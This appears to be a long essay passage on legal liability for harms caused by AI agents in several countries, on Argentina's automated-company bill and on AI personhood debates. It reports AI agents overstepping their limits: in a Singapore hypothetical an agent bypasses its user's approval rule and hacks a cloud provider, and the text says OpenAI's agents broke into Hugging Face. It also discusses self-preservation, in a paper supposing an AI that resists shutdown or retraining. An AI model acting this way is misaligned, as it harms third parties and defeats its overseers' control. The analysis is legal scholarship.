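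If the order stands, the customer can try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. The best claim is probably for breach of contract, since the company offered a spending limit that didn't work. The company will point to its terms of service, which may cap what it owes or warn that agents sometimes do unexpected things.

Tort law is less promising, because the customer has lost only money. The EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't cover such losses, and American courts usually leave them to contract law. Japan seems more generous, since METI treats an agent's false claim about a subsidy as a possible tort. It cites a 2003 Otsu District Court decision that recognised a duty to explain in a similar case. But that duty falls on a seller describing its own product, so courts would have to extend it somewhat to cover a customer whose own agent overspent.

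A Chinese customer would have to prove that the company was careless. The claim in the Hangzhou case failed partly because the user had lost nothing. But this customer lost $6,000, and the ignored limit is some evidence of poor safeguards.

### The faulty instruction

The visitor never accepted anyone's terms of service, so those terms cannot limit her claim. She could sue the developer, the company and the charger's manufacturer, which perhaps should have made a charger that rejects dangerous settings. She could also sue the customer if the customer was careless.

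Her claim is easiest in the EU, where strict liability covers the agent's software. An agent that makes a charger overheat a battery has fairly obviously malfunctioned, so a court might presume a defect. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative can be liable instead, according to EUbusiness.

In Japan and South Korea, her claim depends on how the customer got the software. If it came inside the charger, strict liability applies because the charger is a product. If the customer downloaded it separately, the claimant must prove carelessness.

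Japanese law offers her some help with that. The developer couldn't use the defence that worked for the makers of the car navigation system, because no human made a decision between the agent's instruction and the fire. METI also suggests that robots in open spaces, where they may meet children or elderly people, might need a more general level of safety than robots in a closed warehouse. A court could reason similarly about a home charger. If several companies' carelessness combined to cause the fire, each can be liable for the whole loss, so the visitor could collect from whichever has money.

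In China, fault liability is the default for generative AI, but the reasons for it apply poorly to this accident. According to Chambers, the Hangzhou court refused to treat generative AI as a product because it has no concrete purpose and nobody could test it against quality standards. The court also said that providers can't properly foresee or control what it generates, and that the content doesn't normally pose a high risk. An agent that controls a charger has a definite purpose, its developer can test whether it picks the right voltage, and a mistake can start a fire. The visitor could reasonably argue for strict liability, but she might lose.

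An American visitor would probably plead both negligence and strict product liability, as others suing AI developers have done. Her claim is less certain than a European's but could be worth more, since American juries can award large sums for pain and suffering.

The table sets out both versions. The last column is an estimate, because courts have decided very few cases about agents.

| Legal system | Harm | Whom to sue | What the victim must prove | Main defences | Likely recovery |
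|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Wrong purchase | Seller, then the company | Withdrawal within 14 days; otherwise breach of contract or fault under national law | Late withdrawal; terms of service | The price if returned in time; otherwise uncertain |
| EU | Injury | Developer, company selling under its own brand, charger maker | Defect, injury and the link between them | Nobody could have discovered the defect (in most states) | Medical costs and lost income; pain and suffering if national law allows |
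| United States | Wrong purchase | Seller, then the company | A serious mistake, or breach of contract | The customer's own software erred; terms of service | Often little |
| United States | Injury | Developer, company, charger maker | Carelessness, or a defect if the court treats the agent as a product | Unforeseeable harm; other people's fault | Potentially the highest of the five, including pain and suffering |
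| China | Wrong purchase | Seller, then the company | Return within seven days; otherwise breach of contract or fault | Late return; warnings, safeguards and official filings | The price if returned in time; otherwise perhaps a share |
| China | Injury | Developer, company, charger maker | Fault, or a defect if strict liability applies | Reasonable precautions; other people's fault | Medical costs and lost income, divided by responsibility |
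| Japan | Wrong purchase | Seller, then the company | That the order isn't binding, or the company's breach or carelessness | No-returns notice; sound process and clear warnings | Uncertain |
| Japan | Injury | Developer, company, charger maker | Carelessness, or a defect if the software came inside the charger | Sound process; compliance with guidelines | Full damages if the proof succeeds |
| South Korea | Wrong purchase | Seller, then the company | Return within seven days; otherwise breach of contract or fault | Late return; the agent's order counts as the customer's | The price if returned in time; otherwise uncertain |
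| South Korea | Injury | Developer, company, charger maker | Fault, or a defect if the software came inside the charger | Reasonable care; no defect | Actual loss; up to three times as much if a manufacturer ignored a known defect and the injury is serious |

For injuries, the EU differs most from the other four systems. It treats standalone software as a product, whereas victims elsewhere may have to prove carelessness. For the wrong purchase, the systems differ mostly in the customer's right to return goods. The EU's rules on AI and defective products barely help that customer, who may recover nearly all the money under ordinary consumer law.

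### Why the differences may be shallow

In none of the ten rows can a company escape liability by arguing that the agent is responsible. Every system looks for a human or an organisation to pay. On this view, a developer that moves to another country will face different procedures and sums of money, but it still won't be able to shift the blame to its agent.

Courts outside the five systems take the same approach. According to Solicitors Journal, common-law judges look past software to the people and companies behind it. In 1971, for example, an English court treated a ticket issued by a car park's machine as part of a contract between the driver and the car park's operator.

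The best-known AI example is the Air Canada case. Jake Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot had advised that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "a remarkable submission". He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or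 C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Moffatt won and the Hangzhou user lost, but the two tribunals applied similar tests. Neither test makes a company liable for every wrong answer. The Chinese company could show that it had taken precautions, while Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. Moffatt had also lost money, unlike the Hangzhou user. Much of the apparent conflict between Canada and China therefore comes from differences in the evidence in the two cases.

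The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, reached a similar conclusion in a non-binding statement published in July 2026. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody set out to cause. The taskforce thinks developers and deployers are highly likely to be liable for what AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). If the injured person was also at fault, for example by ignoring a warning, a court can reduce the damages but not to zero.

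Singapore's regulators also start from human responsibility. In January 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a governance framework for agentic AI, which SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* describes as a set of guidelines. An updated version followed in May. Inside Global Tech reports that one of the framework's four pillars is to make humans "meaningfully accountable". The others cover limiting risks in advance, technical controls and user responsibility.

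IMDA's discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) addresses compensation. It summarises talks among more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and industry representatives, including people from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Most participants thought contract and negligence law could handle many cases involving agents, perhaps with some adaptation.

This is good evidence against the idea of a legal vacuum. In each of these countries, a careless company whose agent hurts someone risks having to pay. But the English and Singaporean experts describe cases in which nobody would pay.

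### When everyone was careful

The Singapore group worked through one such case. Alice uses an agent as a personal assistant and tells it to ask her before doing anything high-impact. She wants a place in a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. Her card details are in a document held by a cloud provider whose service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the provider's servers. The hack prolongs the outage and exposes documents belonging to other customers, some of whom become victims of identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent had noted that it would normally consult Alice, but that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

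The victims would run into trouble at every stage of a negligence claim:

- **Duty of care.** The company that built the agent had no relationship with the cloud provider's customers. If it owed them a duty, it might owe one to the whole world.
- **Breach.** The group would judge each party by what it controlled. The model's developer should have trained it to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and the company should have tested the finished agent. Alice need only meet the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and she had been quite careful.
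- **Causation.** The model, the company's design and Alice's instructions all influenced the agent. Its written reasoning may not show what really produced the decision.
- **Remoteness.** Damages cover only foreseeable types of harm, and hacking is an extreme step for an assistant that books classes.

The group accepted that everyone in the chain might have taken reasonable care, in which case the victims could recover nothing in negligence. One reply was that the type of harm usually has to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened. A company that runs a trading agent can foresee that somebody may lose money, even if it doesn't expect the agent to steal from other people's accounts. Some members also argued that agents are already known for surprising behaviour, so anyone who releases one accepts that risk.

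The second argument has become stronger since the paper appeared in May. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a developer would now find it harder to argue that hacking by an agent was unforeseeable. A judge could still find the type of harm too remote in a particular case, and the visitor with burned hands would still prefer the EU's strict liability.

### Who can afford to prove it

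Even if a company was careless, the victim may not be able to prove it. Some members of the Singapore group thought pinpointing an error in a machine-learning system could be nearly impossible, because the fault may lie in the training data and claimants can't easily get the code. Others replied that courts already handle difficult evidence in other fields.

English judges can still ask whether a defendant materially contributed to the damage or, in some cases, whether it materially increased the risk, according to Whittaker in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* But Law Gazette reports that the statement's drafters warned of "liability gaps" where an autonomous system made the decision. Without the presumptions that the Directive gives EU claimants, an English claimant may have to pay lawyers to find out whether a judge will extend an existing exception.

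Moffatt needed none of this, because a screenshot of the chatbot's answer was enough to show the error. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 each way. Moffatt had no lawyer and paid C$125 in tribunal fees. If the dispute had been about why a model ignored a spending limit, one expert could have cost more than the claim was worth. For small losses, access to a cheap tribunal may matter more than the choice between fault and strict liability. The Singapore group suggested simplified forums for consumers' disputes about AI.

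### Losses and contracts that the consensus leaves out

The English and Singaporean documents are also less help with the $6,000, because neither settles whether the order for forty batteries binds the customer. The UK statement excludes the formation of contracts by AI, and the Singapore group considered agency law only briefly.

The nearest precedent in IMDA's paper is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades. After a technical fault at an exchange, a trading program sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. To undo the trades as a mistake, the exchange had to show that the other side knew about the error. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software, found no such knowledge and upheld the trades. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader, seeing what had happened, would have recognised an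 error.

The battery customer would probably lose under the majority's approach, because whoever wrote the seller's checkout software didn't know about the $200 limit. The dissent's approach would help the customer only a little, since an order for forty batteries at the normal price looks much less like a mistake than a price 250 times too high. IMDA leaves open whether either approach suits agents, which may make choices that no programmer or user had considered.

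Moffatt did recover a purely financial loss, but only because the customer had relied on a misleading statement by the chatbot. An agent may overspend without telling its user anything.

Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that English strict liability probably covers a smart fridge with built-in AI but not AI sold as software alone. Singapore's product liability rules don't cover losses from AI. A visitor burned in London or Singapore by a separately downloaded agent would therefore have to prove carelessness, as in Tokyo or Seoul.

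She might also be unable to recover damages from the richest defendant. Whittaker reports that under English law, the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of the model. A company that builds a narrowly targeted application is more likely to be liable.

### Duties before release and who bears the risk

Rules on testing differ too. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the EU requires an assessment before certain high-risk systems reach the market, while American state laws require no prior approval. The EU requirement probably wouldn't cover the battery agent, so this difference matters more for agents used in hiring or lending.

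These duties can also affect who wins in court. In the EU, a company's breach of a safety rule can help the victim's case, while in Japan a company can strengthen its defense by showing that it followed a voluntary guideline.

Companies can also use contracts to pass the risk on. In the Singapore example, the terms made Alice responsible for everything her agent did. The group worried that if every company in the chain disclaimed liability, users would bear the losses. Laws such as Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act restrict some disclaimers, but the group wanted further study of where the limit should be.

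Its members also discussed requiring one company to compensate the victim first and letting it recover the money from others in the chain. Victims would then not have to argue over which company's mistake caused the harm. Opponents feared that open-ended liability would keep firms out of some markets and treat careful developers no better than careless ones. Others answered that even careful developers know their agents are unpredictable when they release them. A compromise might limit strict liability to high-risk uses or sales to consumers, or cap the amount a company could owe. The paper recommends none of these options, so for now a victim in Singapore still has to prove fault in most cases.

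## Whether an AI agent may have legal status

In all five legal systems, liability ultimately falls on a human or an organisation. A country could change that by letting an agent, or a company run only by agents, own money and owe debts in its own name. The European Parliament considered such a status in 2017 but had dropped the idea by 2020. Argentina's government proposed something similar in 2026. Four American states have ruled out such a status.

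An AI agent could be given legal status without anyone assuming that it has feelings. Companies have been legal persons for centuries because that is useful in business. Most companies also have limited liability, so their owners can lose only what they invested. The debate about agents is mainly about limited liability, because it affects who owes the rest of the damages if, for example, an agent's company burns down a kitchen and has only $500.

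### What Argentina's bill would allow

President Javier Milei's government in Argentina sent its companies bill to Congress on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill would replace a 1972 law. Officials promoted "non-human corporations", but the bill itself, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), uses the term "Automated Company". Article 14 defines this as a company of any ordinary type that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other people for its day-to-day operations.

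Such a company could, like any other Argentine company, own property, make contracts, sue and hold shares in other companies. If its founders named no purpose, it could take up any lawful business. It would not need an office, because an electronic address would be enough for legal notices.

Article 1 of the text still requires one or more persons who commit to contribute something, and the founding document must identify them. Article 14 does not make an AI agent a person, so an agent could run the company's business but not own the company. Some coverage goes further than the text. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes AI agents owning a company that has no shareholders.

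The draft lets one company be the sole member of another, which can be the sole member of a third, so several companies could still separate an agent from the human owner who profits from it.

A separate chapter of the draft creates a company type for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members run them through rules coded on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. The draft sets firmer rules on human involvement for DAOs than for ordinary companies that declare themselves automated. A DAO's administrators must be human, and whoever sets one up has unlimited liability for its obligations until it is registered. According to The Next Web, a DAO subject to money-laundering rules also needs a human compliance officer.

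### Who would answer for the debts

An automated company would pay from its own assets for the harm its agents caused. Its members would owe only the contributions they had promised, even if the company left wages or taxes unpaid.

The main exception, in Article 3, would let a court make members or controllers pay if they had used the company to break the law, act in bad faith or frustrate other people's rights. The victim would not have to prove an intent to defraud. But under the draft, courts would have to apply this exception narrowly and only to the case in front of them. Members who took part in the wrongdoing could also be personally liable. A company whose business was mainly criminal would face liquidation, and its administrators and any members who could not show good faith would have to cover its debts.

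If an automated company had supplied the agent that set fire to the battery, the injured visitor could sue the company and collect whatever assets it had. Those might be very small, because the draft lets members choose any amount of capital. Members would normally pay in a quarter of their cash contributions at the start, but the founding document could set a different percentage.

The disclosure rules would let a seller learn that the customer was a company without staff, but not whether it could pay for forty batteries. The company must state in its founding document that it is automated, include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and publish the names of its members and administrators. Anyone could read its file in the public registry for free, but the draft keeps accounting and financial information out of that file.

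### An amendment and a rival bill

The Senate's General Legislation Committee held its first hearing on the bill on 24 June. Progress then stalled until the committee resumed its debate in August, as Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado*. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) described the latest changes on 20 August, when the bill was still in committee and more hearings were due.

By then the government had made a concession. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced that every automated company would need a human or legal person responsible for it. El Día concludes that this rules out a company with no human involvement. Whether it does depends on the final wording, because a legal person can be a company. If one automated company could be responsible for another, the amendment would change little.

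Some opposition to the bill is unrelated to AI. La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reports that registry officials from La Pampa and La Rioja objected at a hearing that the bill would take over provincial powers. The senate of Corrientes, another province, raised the same concern in its *Resolución Nº 14*. Company-law specialists disagreed about the reform as a whole, and one, Eduardo Favier Dubois, asked senators to reject it and update the existing law instead.

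A rival bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would keep automated companies but attach more conditions. Each company would have to appoint a human living in Argentina to answer for the lawful operation of its system and for what it owes to consumers, workers and the tax authorities. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, administrators and members who tolerated the vacancy would be personally liable for obligations that arose during it.

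The company would also have to keep records that let an outsider reconstruct its important automated decisions, and larger or riskier companies would have to buy liability insurance. These conditions would help the visitor with burned hands far more than the word "Automatizada". They would also make Argentina less attractive to the businesses the government hopes to win.

### Milei, Harari and the empty company

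The government's case is partly economic. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, predicted that AI agents would produce 90 percent of GDP within ten years. According to El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, he imagined a country of 50 million people and 500 million agents that would produce for the whole world and pay taxes in Argentina. Alejandro Rodríguez, a former member of Congress, questioned whether Argentina would be the only country competing for them, and said the plan might multiply GDP sixfold without creating any jobs.

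Officials also argue that the risks are manageable. Sturzenegger told senators there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe, as Ybarra (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*. At the same hearing, Alejandro Ramírez, head of the national companies inspectorate, said the reform would not change the rules on civil and criminal liability, according to the Senado de la Nación's *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*.

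The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that a company without a clearly accountable human creates a liability gap that company law is supposed to prevent. An AI can't go to prison, so it may take risks that would frighten a human manager, and it may be unusually good at finding loopholes. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari replied that the Dutch company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire.

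Milei replied on 18 June in an English-language communiqué, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente Javier Milei, 2026). His best argument is that if AI-run businesses are riskier, it matters more to know which assets belong to them, because a victim can then claim against those assets. He would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection at all. This is a fair answer to the problem of the ownerless "wolf" that Weinstock and his colleagues described, since a registered company at least has a name and an address.

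But the argument assumes that the company has some net worth, and the government's draft does not require it to have much. A victim who wins a judgment against a company with no assets is barely better off than one who can't find anyone to sue. Milei could fix this by requiring minimum capital or insurance, as the rival bill does for some companies.

Milei also found a contradiction between Harari's claim that an AI cannot be punished and his claim that bankruptcy would be like death to it and that it would do anything to survive. Milei concluded that companies run by AI might well be more cautious than those run by humans. Both men are guessing about the agent's motives. When a company is wound up, the model that ran it still exists and may be running thousands of other companies. Whether an agent tries to avoid bankruptcy depends on how its developer trained it and what its deployer told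 it to do.

Milei's account of the Dutch East India Company is more accurate than Harari's. The Dutch state gave the company the power to keep an army and govern territory, and an Argentine company would have neither power. But Harari's point about prison doesn't depend on the comparison. Milei replied that the penalties for companies whose human managers do wrong would also apply to AI-run companies. Those penalties would come out of the company's assets, so the question is again how much money it has.

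### Four states that say no

Idaho banned AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee has since done the same. Idaho's law denies personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excludes much the same things from its legal definition of a person. Utah forbids any government body in the state from granting or recognising the personhood of various things, including AI, bodies of water, plants and the weather.

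Those lists show that legislators were more worried about legal rights for nature than about AI. Campaigners had been trying to win such rights, and some had succeeded. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and voters in Toledo, Ohio, adopted a bill of rights for Lake Erie in 2019, which a federal judge struck down a year later. In Utah, activists wanted rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Legislators who wanted to stop these campaigns added AI to the list of things that should not become legal persons. Tennessee's law, by contrast, was aimed at machines.

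The bans have little immediate effect, since no American court or legislature had made an AI a person. They mostly stop judges from moving toward AI personhood and prevent cities and agencies from experimenting with it. They might also help rule out the defence that Air Canada tried, though California's AB 316 does so more directly, without discussing personhood.

These laws also don't clearly stop an agent from running a company, because the company would be the legal person and the agent would only make its decisions. Tennessee and Utah have statutes that let DAOs register as companies. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors or managers, which would affect automated companies much more than a ban on personhood alone.

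### Companies that software might already run

Some scholars think American law already allows what Milei proposes, and perhaps more. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described how software could end up in control of a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of company whose owners, called members, can write most of the rules themselves:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
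2. The person writes an operating agreement, the company's internal contract, which commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person gives the company some money or other property.
4. The person resigns and leaves the company with no members.

The result is a zero-member LLC, a legal person controlled by software that is not itself a legal person. The LLC has no human owner who could overrule the software.

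The last step is the weak point, because many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain period, often 90 days. Bayern argues that under a widely used model law this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can change. If a court disagreed, two LLCs could each become the other's only member, so neither would ever lack a member. Matthew Scherer, an employment lawyer who has written on AI regulation, replied in 2018 that legislators had never meant to allow companies without members and that judges would probably not read the statutes that way.

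The law professor Lynn LoPucki took Bayern's idea seriously and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies controlled by algorithms would probably do best at crime and other antisocial business, because an algorithm cannot be imprisoned and can copy itself elsewhere if the authorities pursue it. He also doubted that any one state could stop these companies while other states competed for company registrations.

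DAO statutes offer a more official route to legal status. Vermont passed a law on blockchain-based companies in 2018, and Wyoming, Tennessee and Utah followed with laws on DAOs between 2021 and 2023. Wyoming's original version let an algorithm manage a DAO as long as its members could update the underlying code. It also dissolved any DAO that did nothing for a year.

States passed these laws mainly to protect people, not software. If a DAO has no registered company, a court may treat everyone who votes in it as a partner with unlimited liability. In 2023, a federal judge in California let victims pursue that argument against holders of the tokens that governed bZx, a cryptocurrency lending service, after hackers stole about $55 million from its users.

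DAOs have registered under these statutes, but there is no well-documented case of anyone completing all of Bayern's steps and leaving an AI agent in control of a company with no human owner. Legal uncertainty is one reason. Banks also want to know which human is behind an account, and someone must file the company's taxes. Perhaps most importantly, the founder gains little from the last step, giving up the company. An owner who keeps the company and lets an agent run it can still collect the profits, and limited liability protects the owner either way.

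That version needs no new law in most places. In Delaware, for example, a corporation must have human directors, but they can let an agent do nearly all of the work. Argentina's bill would make this arrangement official and give it a name. It would not settle whether courts and registries in other countries have to recognise such a company.

### Giving an agent something to lose

Other scholars want agents to have legal status because they think it would make people safer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider a future AI that has its own goals and can plan. If its goals differ from those of humans, they may want to shut it down or retrain it. The AI would want to avoid that, and humans would know this.

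Each side therefore has a reason to strike first, even though both would be better off if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of peace wouldn't solve it, because neither side could rely on the other to keep the promise.

Salib and Goldstein would give such an AI the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who wrongs it. The AI could then sell its work and keep what it earned. Each trade might be small, but if either side attacked the other, it would lose all the future trades it expected. An AI with property could also pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit might influence it as it does a company. Salib and Goldstein do not extend the argument to rights such as voting, which would not make trade more valuable.

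The argument holds only if the AI wants things consistently over time and humans have something to offer it. If an AI became so capable that it could take what it wanted at little risk, future trade with humans might not be valuable enough to deter it. The argument also has little bearing on today's shopping agents, which have no savings to protect and don't care whether their deployers go bankrupt.

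In a later paper, *How to Count AIs*, Salib, Goldstein and the law professor Yonathan Arbel propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs manage. The aim is to tell agents apart even when they copy themselves or switch models halfway through a task. Each A-corp would appear in a public registry, which would connect the agent's acts to the company's human owners.

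The A-corp is also supposed to sort agents into units that the law can influence. Suppose one A-corp holds $100,000 and some computing power. The AIs that manage it can use those resources for their goals, so they have a reason to keep out any AI that would spend them on something else. Over time, each A-corp should end up with a fairly stable set of goals and something to lose if a court orders it to pay. As with the earlier proposal, this only works if the agents pursue goals over long periods, though the registry would be useful even if they don't.

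Critics worry mainly about how owners would use an agent's legal status. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons to escape their own obligations. An owner could let the agent's company take the risks, withdraw the profits and abandon the company after an accident. The experts who opposed the European Parliament's "electronic persons" had a similar concern about manufacturers.

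Owners can already limit their liability by dividing a business among ordinary companies. In 1966 New York's highest court considered a taxi business divided among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. A pedestrian badly injured by one of the cabs sought compensation from the owner's other assets, but the court refused to allow this on the facts he had alleged. An owner can divide a business more cheaply with AI agents, since each taxi company still needed cabs and drivers.

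### Zucca's model of cheap companies and shared failures

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank uses an economic model to examine when AI personhood would leave people with enough reason to take care. He treats personhood as a grant of limited liability, according to the abstract of his paper reproduced in Solum (2026), *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*. In his analysis, AI entities differ from ordinary firms because they cost almost nothing to create and many of them run on the same AI model.

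An invented example shows how capital requirements fail when agents are cheap to create. A business runs 100 agents, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of causing an accident that costs $1 million, so the business should expect about one accident a year. The law requires $50,000 of capital for each agent. If a single company runs all 100 agents, it has $5 million and can pay for the accident. It would spend up to about $500,000 a year on a safety measure that halved the risk.

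Now the owner puts each agent in its own company. The total capital is still $5 million, and every company meets the requirement. But when an agent causes an accident, its company can pay only $50,000, and the victim bears the other $950,000. The same safety measure now saves the owner about $25,000 a year, so the owner will not buy it if it costs more.

Regulators could require somewhat larger companies, but with four agents in each, the victim would still bear 80 percent of the loss. Zucca similarly finds that entities with only a few units of activity keep most of the liability shield.

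Compulsory insurance may be a solution if agents fail independently of each other. If each of 100,000 agents has a 1% chance of causing an accident in a given year, and the average accident costs $1 million, there will be close to 1,000 accidents a year, costing about $1 billion in total. Because an insurer can predict that total, it can charge each agent's company roughly $10,000, plus a share of its own costs.

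The shared model undermines this pooling of risk. Suppose the accidents come from one defect in the model behind all 100,000 agents, and something has a 1 percent chance of triggering it each year. The average loss is still $1 billion a year. But in most years there is no loss, and in a bad year every agent fails at once and the loss is $100 billion. Adding more agents to the insurance pool makes the bad year worse, because they all have the same defect.

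Even careful deployers could do little to prevent such a failure. The developer could prevent it, but under current liability rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause. Zucca compares this to securitization, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors, who then bear most of the losses. The developer is like the lender and the victims are like the investors, except that the victims never chose to take the risk and cannot set a price for it.

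After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in the United States and Europe made such lenders keep at least 5 percent of the risk. Zucca calculates that a developer would have to keep nearly all the loss that deployers cannot pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work a developer does, the developer would have to bear the full harm from its defects.

Stricter capital rules can also fail if regulators borrow the wrong standard. Insurers in the EU must hold enough capital to have a 99.5 percent chance of surviving the year, which means withstanding all but the worst year in 200. A shared defect with a 1 in 500 chance of causing a disaster each year could fall outside that standard. A developer that made the disaster ten times less likely would then have to hold just as much capital as before, so the rule would not reward the improvement.

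Zucca concludes that limited liability for AI entities can work under certain conditions. The law should combine the liability of all entities under the same owner's control, so that the owner gains nothing by splitting them. Developers should be liable for defects in their models and hold enough capital to pay. Regulators should judge capital rules by whether they reward prevention as well as whether they keep companies solvent.

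The model is theoretical, and it probably overstates the danger to some creditors. A bank or a large supplier can refuse to deal with a company that has no money, or ask its owner for a guarantee. The visitor with burned hands and Hugging Face had no chance to do either.

Milei's forecast makes Zucca's first condition more important. Milei expects AI to produce many small firms instead of a few giants, and he presents this as protection against concentrated power. But in Zucca's model, many small firms with little capital defeat the capital requirement. Under the government's draft, a victim could hold a firm's owner liable only if a court set aside the company's separate legal personality in that case. The rival bill's insurance requirement would cover scattered accidents better than a failure shared by many firms. Neither bill's rules on automated companies would make the developer of an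 AI model liable for a defect in it.

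## The view that risky agents will move to permissive countries

In Zucca's model, an owner avoids paying for accidents by dividing a business among many poorly funded companies. An owner could also put one of those companies in a country with weak rules. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala compares developers who do this to merchants who once avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. Marwala argues that when safety audits in one country seem too burdensome, developers may move the work instead of stopping it, and that avoiding safety rules can become a competitive advantage. A developer that spends six months testing a shopping agent could lose its customers to a rival abroad that skipped the tests.

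### A game between governments and companies

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain how such a move could happen. They describe a three-step game in which governments and companies respond to one another.

A government that decides to regulate a new technology usually regulates only what happens on its own territory, where it has police and officials, because enforcing a law abroad is expensive.

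The company then chooses between complying, leaving the market and what the three scholars call evasion, which means moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the first country. Evasion can be legal. It is hard for a car maker, since customs officers can seize cars at the port, and much easier for an online casino. Google arguably did this with Google Books. It scanned the books in the United States, where courts accepted the copying as fair use, and people in Europe could still use the service. Because copyright law is territorial, Google avoided liability in the EU for the scanning.

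Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. After a US court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give emails stored in Europe to the FBI, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American companies to obey a warrant or subpoena for their data wherever they keep it.

When only one government makes choices, the game can end in no regulation, compliance, a mix of compliance and evasion, or companies leaving the market.

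The case for expecting companies to move is stronger if host governments benefit too. A company that saves money by moving can share the savings with its new host, for example through jobs and taxes. The host then has a reason to keep its rules weak, especially if most of the harm happens to foreigners. In Ireland, the main example, tech companies brought high salaries and more exports, which encouraged the government to cut taxes and regulation further. Luxembourg and the Netherlands offered similar incentives. In a shorter article, Lancieri and colleagues add that tech companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator, so that it protected the industry instead of enforcing EU privacy law. On this account, companies can help to create a permissive country even if none exists at the start.

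The game with several governments also has four possible outcomes. Countries may keep their own rules and tolerate some evasion, or they may agree on common rules. Companies may follow one strict country's rules everywhere, as Apple did when it put the EU's standard charging socket on iPhones worldwide. Or countries may insist on incompatible rules, whatever that costs companies.

Lancieri and colleagues expect countries' AI rules to be mostly incompatible, with occasional cooperation among friendly countries, because governments consider AI too important to let foreigners regulate it. They see a race to the bottom as a risk, but not the most likely result. They also call evasion "relatively rare", even among digital companies, so their model explains when developers would benefit from moving but does not predict that most will.

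The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU. A developer may therefore reduce its legal risk by training a model elsewhere and selling it in the EU.

### Offshore AI

In *Offshore*, an article for the national security site Lawfare, Nussbaum (2023) expects AI companies to copy the methods of offshore finance. For example, an oligarch's yacht may belong to a company in the Cayman Islands, which belongs to another in Jersey, which belongs to a trust in Liechtenstein. Tax officials in any one of these places see only part of the arrangement.

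Nussbaum imagines a firm that wants to sell election misinformation to a political party in a neighbouring country. A holding company in Bermuda could license a model from an Irish firm, buy training data in a country with few privacy rules, rent a data centre in Brazil and send the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. An investigator would need help from at least five governments, some of which earn money from the arrangement.

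The same competition exists inside the United States, where Delaware attracts companies and South Dakota attracts trusts. Nussbaum also reasons that if the owners of huge, easily tracked ships can register them in lenient countries, software should be even harder to hold to one country's rules. In 2023 the best models belonged to large firms with a lot to lose, but Nussbaum expected smaller and cheaper models to spread to firms with less to lose. Tens of thousands of companies now adapt general models to their own tasks, according to Lancieri and colleagues.

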